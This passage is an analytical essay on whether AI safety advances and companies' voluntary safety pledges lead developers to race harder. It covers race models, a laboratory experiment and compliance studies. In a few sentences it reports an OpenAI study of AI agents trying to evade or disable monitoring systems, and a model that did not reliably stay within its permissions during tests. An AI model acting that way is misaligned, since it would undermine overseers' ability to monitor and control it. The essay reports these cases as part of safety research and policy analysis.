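An AI developer that drops a precaution may overtake a rival that keeps it, whereas a government gains nothing by breaking a human rights treaty sooner than its neighbours. Competition also changes the response to a safety gain. A driver with better brakes speeds up because he wants to get home sooner or enjoys driving fast, but a developer whose systems become safer may speed up because it expects its rival to do the same.

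### The safety–performance tradeoff

In 2022, Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe wrote a working paper with a model of this choice, which Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web app. The app's makers begin with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act as people want, and every company learns about it. Yet a few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

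The model starts with a curve showing the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, as long as it avoids a disaster. A safety advance shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. Each developer then chooses a point on the new curve and can trade some or all of the added safety for better performance.

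A simplified version shows how the whole gain can disappear. Suppose two identical developers choose performance levels *p* and *q*. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and each unit of its performance adds *k* to the chance of one. The first developer wants to win without a disaster, so it makes this expression as large as possible:

*p*²/(*p*² + *q*²) × (1 − *k·p*)

The first part is its chance of winning and the second is its chance of avoiding a disaster. When the two developers are level, 1% more performance raises the first part by about 1% and lowers the second by about *k·p*/(1 − *k·p*) percent. The two changes cancel out when *k·p* is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50% whatever the value of *k*.

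The model also has a performance boundary, beyond which further improvement is prohibitively expensive. The table puts it at 20.

| Risk per unit of performance (*k*) | Performance each developer wants | Performance it builds | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 4% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 50% |
| 2.5% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 1% | 50 | 20 | 20% |

If an advance cuts *k* from 5% to 4%, both developers raise their performance to 12.5 and the risk stays at 50%. With unchanged performance the risk would have fallen to 40%, so the offset share is 1. Each developer still wins half the time. The developers reach the boundary only when *k* falls below 2.5%, and the rest of the gain then has to go to safety.

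Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety advances may help most when developers care little about safety, because reckless developers are already at the boundary, while more careful ones still have room to turn a small advance into performance. But if safer methods also help researchers invent more powerful systems, the boundary moves out and some of the risk compensation returns.

An advance can even raise total risk in the model, but only if it works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular mathematical rule to decide who wins. The app's makers call both assumptions restrictive and think this result is highly unlikely in practice.

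### How much of a safety gain developers give back

The offset is smaller in other models. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. In the main scenario, each lab spends half of its computing power on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results are illustrations rather than predictions.

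When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 66%, whereas it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept the same speed. Their response cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk, and up to a third when the productivity improvement is larger.

Cheaper computing power can have a worse effect, even though developers could spend the savings on safety. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a developer divides its computing power between safety and performance. If it doubles both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

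2^(*α* − *θβ*)

Here *α* and *β* measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing power, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. With *α* and *β* at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 but fall by 29% if *θ* is 2. Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidising a company that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety. But a subsidy so large that the rivals can't compete makes a disaster very unlikely, because the subsidised company no longer has to race.

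Whether a lab can offset outside safety work also depends on the order of events. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a lab that fixes its capabilities before outsiders add their safety work, so it has no chance to offset that work. In practice, labs and outsiders keep responding to each other. A comment on *Notes on risk compensation* adds that safety research can help even where developers might offset all of it, because it gives them a shared understanding of the danger. The developer that most underestimates the risk is then less likely to press ahead.

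All these models assume that developers weigh safety against performance or speed. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* cautions that lost usefulness may not be the main reason a precaution is politically difficult. Other factors might lead a company to reject a precaution that barely reduces usefulness, and a model of this kind would not predict that.

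### Delaying failure until systems are more powerful

In the table above, performance doubles from 10 to 20 while the chance of disaster stays at 50%. If more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, the expected damage still rises.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, build a general argument against safety measures on this possibility. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Their argument about AI has four premises:

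1. A safety failure will occur, such as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

They present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a conclusion that is hard to believe. They don't extend it to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments.

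The premise that failure is certain needs the most support. If the chance of failure is 10% every year, failure is eventually certain. But if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance of ever failing is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve that reliably, because it depends on fallible people and because precision gets harder to achieve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. Those are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't establish that a very large one is certain. And a measure with a real chance of preventing failure altogether can be worth taking even if it would make a failure worse when one does happen.

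Cappelen and colleagues themselves give an example that threatens the second premise. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but we should obviously save it. They reply that we can't be sure which later AI disasters will happen, and that an early disaster might prompt precautions against a bigger one. That possible benefit has to be weighed against the people the early disaster kills. They also accept that some measures both prevent a failure and soften it, like handles that the climber can grab as she falls.

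The third premise fits a safety advance that developers fully offset, but not every measure. For example, a limit on training compute would slow the growth in AI's power, so the first failure could come later without involving a more powerful system. The fourth premise is hard to reject, except in special cases such as keeping a promise.

An empty pledge doesn't meet the third premise, because it does nothing to delay failure. But it could do harm in another way, which Cappelen and colleagues mention without offering evidence that it happens. AI that seems safe may attract more funding, which speeds up progress and brings a disaster sooner. This would be false assurance among investors.

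### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran one of two competing companies. In every round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and if they tied, the companies split the prize.

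A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90%. The middle columns of the table give a player's expected winnings against a rival who always plays safe, in a nine-round race (the average length under the rules).

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe | Unsafe choices by participants after round 1 |
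|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 | 56% |

Participants took fewer risks when the maximum risk was 60% than when it was 10%, but raising it to 90% made no difference. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned only the comparison between 60% and 90%, and added the 10% group later. South Africans made up 69% of that group but only 23% of the 60% group, so something other than the risk may explain the difference in behaviour. That difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour.

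The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. In one version of the analysis, the odds of that choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which a player had chosen unsafe development, that player was estimated to be slightly more likely to repeat it if they were ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against treating the results as causal.

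A player who trusted a rival to play safe had a strong incentive to cheat. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe choice raised the player's expected winnings from 59 to 99, because an extra half step was enough to win the whole prize. Yet players tended to play safe after their rival had done so. This is mildly encouraging for safety pledges, but players saw their rival's choice after every round and never had to rely on a promise. A setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

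### When trust in a rival's pledge slows a developer

A pledge can only change what developers expect of each other, whereas a safety advance moves the tradeoff curve.

In the simplified model, each developer chose a performance of 10 when *k* was 5%. Suppose both promise to stop at 5, and one believes the other. Its best choice then falls to about 7.6. It still breaks its own promise, because a little extra performance greatly improves its chances against a slow rival.

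Now suppose the rival was lying and stays at 10. The trusting developer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 36%, but the chance of disaster also falls, from 50% to about 46%, so false assurance makes this race slightly safer. In the earlier model of one person's choice, false assurance increased harm because the person thought his own activity had become less dangerous. Here the developer still knows how dangerous its system is, but sees less need to hurry.

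With more developers, trust can have the opposite effect. Gan finds that when one lab slows down a little, the others slow down too only if

prize / surviving value > *N*(*N* − 2)

where *N* is the number of labs and the surviving value is what each lab keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe. With two labs, the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the surviving value, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller, the other labs speed up. Their chances of winning have moved closer to even, where an extra month's lead improves them most.

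Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model developers that make an explicit promise and then keep or break it. In their main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, but the developer loses everything with probability *r*. If the final prize is large compared with any earlier income, a developer's expected share of it per unit of time is roughly as follows:

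| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its promise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer breaks its promise | 1.5(1 − *r*) | 0.75(1 − *r*) |

Whether trust helps depends on the risk:

- **Below 33%**, both developers do better if both race, so a promise to be safe only costs them money. The model ignores harm to anyone else.
- **Between 33% and 67%**, both do better if both keep their promises, but each can gain by cheating a rival that keeps its word. Trust invites defection.
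- **Above 67%**, a developer that trusts its rival does best to keep its own promise, and one that distrusts its rival does best to break it. Trust slows the race.

Even in that last range, trust is fragile at first, because a developer that trusts one that cheats gets nothing. Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that copy more successful ones. Without pledges or penalties, safe development prevailed only when the risk was above about 78%.

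A further version of the model adds a penalty that slows developers that break a promise. If the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 1, the cheat is no faster than an honest rival and still runs the risk of disaster, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. If it cuts the speed to just 1.2, cheating a trusting rival is worthwhile only when the risk is below 58%. In the simulations, commitments with penalties reduced unsafe development over much of the middle range, whether a rival or an outside institution imposed the penalty. But developers that made false pledges could survive when punishing them slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

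Only joining is voluntary in this model, so the paper is not a defence of weak agreements, though its title may suggest one. A developer that joins and cheats can be slowed down, while one that refuses to join can race without penalty. The model also assumes that the other party sees every violation. A company that quietly skips a safety test may be much harder to catch, and if rivals did catch it, they would still have to decide whether to act, the problem Iklé raised about arms control.

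### When restraint lasts

Gan's model shows why labs that fear a catastrophe might still break a pledge to slow down. Each lab weighs another month of delay against what it would lose. If the labs chose one pace for everyone, they would accept the delay whenever it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25% a month, which is their discount rate, *r*. A racing lab accepts it only if the cut is at least

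*N·r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, the main scenario gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. The threshold is so high because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates and stands to win the prize from its rivals. If all three promised to go at the safer pace, each would gain by secretly speeding up.

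A binding rule for all three labs would lengthen the period from 18 months to 69 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one lab adopted that pace, its rivals would cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. Restraint by one lab therefore reduces the risk in this scenario, but only by 27% as much as the common rule does.

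Gan also applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race, but its audits could lead companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. On these assumptions, even a weak agreement reduces risk if it produces real safety work, and otherwise leaves risk unchanged.

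Labs would keep to the safer pace without a binding rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Gan admits that labs actually publish late and incompletely, and that publication would also benefit foreign rivals. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities, so a pledge to slow down needs a way for rivals to see each other's progress.

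## What AI companies' safety pledges have done to their behaviour

None of the main safety pledges by AI companies gives rivals or the public a reliable way to check whether a company is keeping its pledges. Governments negotiated some of them, and the companies also wrote their own frontier safety policies, which set rules for their most capable models.

| Pledge | Who made it | Main promises | Who checks |
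|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies, plus Apple in 2024 | Test models for dangers, protect them from theft, share and publish information about risks | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety policy with danger thresholds; don't develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed them | Mostly the companies |
| Companies' own policies, from 2023 | Each company separately | Test for dangerous capabilities; add safeguards or hold a model back if it crosses a threshold | Mostly the company |
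| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor that each company chooses |

The first version of the 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so a company could sign it without having any model it covered. Two months later, a new version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's best.

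The Seoul commitments go further than the others because companies promise not to build a model they can't make safe enough. But each company decides how much risk is too much. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) similarly criticises the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because the companies write their own rules, grade their own compliance and can revise the rules whenever they like.

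The 2026 accord adds an outside auditor and obliges companies to fix the problems an audit finds, but not to withhold a model that fails. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises compliance. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signers haven't agreed on a common testing method, although they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements for auditors.

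### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator these documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

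| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| Nine other companies | 37% to 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%, but companies did much better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies had no such models and passed automatically; the others averaged 84% |
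| Sharing information about risks | About 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing with the government |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. Wang and colleagues give companies' average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, but the company scores they describe fit 17%.

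A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish evidence of compliance, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

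The larger problem is that the study has no scores from before the companies signed, which makes it hard to tell whether the pledges changed their behaviour. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

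Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create an "illusion" of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Their scores show how this could happen, since for nearly half of what companies promised, the public can't confirm that they followed through. But the study didn't measure what people believed.

### Weaker promises in 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did.

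Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Other experts might have given higher grades. The finding about pause promises depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

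The grades also allow a rough comparison between companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments and companies that didn't.

| Company | Signed in 2023? | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, through Google | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
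| xAI | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | F |

Only one of the four signers got a lower grade than in December, compared with three of the four non-signers that the experts graded both times. If signing made companies careless, the signers' grades should have fallen more. This evidence against risk compensation is weak because the sample is tiny, the comparison starts more than two years after the companies signed, and some non-signers had made other pledges.

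Z.ai and Mistral, for example, signed the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety policy by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still hadn't published one and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The two companies may have signed for the reputational benefit, or they may have meant to comply and then given the work a low priority. Either way, anyone who assumed in 2024 that all the signers would soon have such policies overestimated the protection the commitments provided.

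### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

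The condition about competitors suggests that Anthropic was worried about falling behind, not that it felt better protected, so its decision isn't by itself evidence of risk compensation. A company could make the same decision while believing AI was becoming more dangerous, if it thought rivals would build the dangerous systems anyway. OpenAI's policy has a similar exception, which, according to The AI Downside, lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a model first.

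Removing the promise also left Anthropic no freer to continue than if it had never made one. So the removal shows that the promise was less durable than it looked, but not that it increased risk. The removal may even have corrected some false assurance by giving outsiders who had trusted the promise a public reason to stop relying on it.

The promise could still have increased risk before Anthropic removed it. Suppose Anthropic's leaders approved larger models in 2024 and 2025 partly because they could tell themselves, their staff and their investors that the company would stop if tests went badly. The promise would then have encouraged them to take more risk, as better brakes can tempt a driver to speed up. When Anthropic removed the promise, it would have lost the safeguard but kept the larger models.

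To show that this happened, someone would need records of how the company made those decisions. Competition alone could explain its pace, since companies that had made weaker promises, or none, were also racing to build larger models.

The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic restore the promise. That would help only if Anthropic kept the promise under the same competitive pressure that led the company to abandon it.

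### Whether anyone relied on the pledges

The evidence is best for the second of the four steps by which a pledge could add risk, that people overrate their protection, but only if anyone believed the pledges. Outsiders can confirm much less than companies promised, and the strongest promises turned out to be easy to withdraw.

The companies want people to feel reassured. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg presented the 2026 accord as a reason for confidence, but also said that it was only a start. His remarks don't show whether anybody believed him.

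There is little sign that the accord made the American public complacent. In late November 2026, two months after it was signed, *SEC plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term for AI* (Beyoud and Gray, 2026) described AI's public image as unfavourable and said that voters had made this clear in the midterm elections. However, people can dislike AI for reasons unrelated to safety, such as its effect on jobs, and may still overrate the accord.

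Customers heard warnings as well as reassurance. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio approved of the accord's emphasis on accountability but told federal agencies to prepare for mistakes by AI systems. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure said agencies should "assume something will go wrong" and keep protected copies of their data. Both companies sell products for this purpose, but the advice is sensible. Nobody has reported whether agencies followed it or had dropped any precautions because of the accord.

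Some people might see the US government's preference for self-regulation as a sign that the accord made it complacent. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), contrasts the accord with a June presidential order that set up voluntary government checks of frontier models before release. Trump described the new approach as "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

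However, the government could have chosen a light approach because it wanted rapid AI development, and then used the accord to defend that choice. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* says that Trump continued to support rapid development and was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October, he announced an interagency group that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The government may do little with that report, but it probably wouldn't have asked for one if it thought the accord had solved the problem.

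The companies are the least likely to overrate their pledges, because they know how much they have done to keep them. They seem to have expanded their testing since the accord. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from 13 November which argued that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves in a longer conversation. In October, OpenAI published a study that tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated cases of AI agents trying to evade or disable them.

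This is some evidence against the idea that the accord made companies careless. But nobody has published figures comparing how much testing the companies did before and after signing. More capable models also need more tests, so a company could test more than before and still leave a larger share of the dangers unexamined.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also held back some of their work in 2026, at some disadvantage to themselves. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

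In September, OpenAI went further and said it would pause training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for public release in October. Reuters attributed the decision to internal safety tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

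These decisions would be hard to explain if pledges had made the companies complacent. They also show that a company can pause without a promise to do so, since Anthropic had dropped its promise in February. The 2026 accord can't have caused the pauses because the companies hadn't signed it yet.

OpenAI's own policy may have had some effect. In August, the company said it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability, the highest in that policy. It then paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A written threshold can make it easier for a safety team to demand a pause, even if managers can rewrite the policy later. But OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious, such as its reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

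A company that pauses after a scare may have been careless until then, so the pauses don't show how careful the companies had been earlier in the year. Most of the pauses were also brief, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. The July index's expert grades cover evidence only up to 3 June, so they don't reflect the pauses or Astra's release.

### Laws that made promises compulsory

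Legislators have since turned some of the promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still weaken its policy, even by withdrawing a promise to pause, but it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, report serious incidents, and secure their models against theft and attack. Model security was the area where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence that companies were keeping their 2023 commitments.

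These laws seem to have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued fuller safety policies as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that some still lacked independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. All five companies had promised to write such policies well before the deadlines, so the laws probably explain at least some of the improvement.

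The earlier promises may have helped legislators by showing that such policies were practical. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a federal safety framework. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The proposal shows that a company that made voluntary commitments can go on to support binding rules, but it isn't proof that pledges lead to strict laws, because OpenAI has an interest in shaping any federal law.

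### What would show that pledges increased risk

Researchers could test whether the accord makes companies less careful by comparing signers with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither signed. Both companies develop AI models, so they are better comparisons than other guests such as AMD, which mainly makes chips.

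Suppose that signers spent an average of 10 weeks testing each new model before the accord and 7 weeks afterwards, while the other companies went from 10 weeks to 8. The companies that didn't sign presumably cut their testing because of competition or better testing tools, which leaves 1 week of the signers' 3-week cut that the accord might explain.

| What to compare | What would suggest offsetting | What else could cause it |
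|---|---|---|
| Time between major releases | It shrinks more among signers | Signers have more computing power or better research tools |
| Spending on safety | It falls among signers relative to other companies | Total research budgets grow so fast that safety's share falls even as the amount rises |
| Safety staff | Signers move people to other work | AI systems take over part of the safety work |
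| Depth of testing before release | Signers run fewer or easier tests for each danger | Better tests find the same problems in less time |

None of these measures is enough alone. A shorter gap between releases, for example, might mean that a company is releasing many small improvements instead of occasional large ones. If safety spending and test depth both fell among signers, with no similar fall at other companies, that would be much harder to explain without the accord.

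Researchers should also look at dangers that the accord doesn't mention. It names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. If signers kept testing for these but cut back on tests for, say, manipulation of users, the accord might have made them feel they had done enough. Or they might simply have moved staff to the work that auditors would check. Interviews with the staff who planned the tests could help distinguish between these explanations.

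The six signers probably differ from Microsoft and Amazon in ways that matter to the comparison, so researchers would need several years of data from before the accord to check that the two groups had been following similar trends. Microsoft also depends partly on OpenAI's models, so a change at OpenAI could affect both groups. With so few companies, one unusual decision could change the result.

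Most of this information isn't public. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, saying what they have done to fulfil it and whether they changed anything because of it. For the 2026 accord, that would be at the end of March 2027. The auditors could collect the same figures each year, but under the accord they report to a committee of the company's board, which doesn't have to publish the figures.
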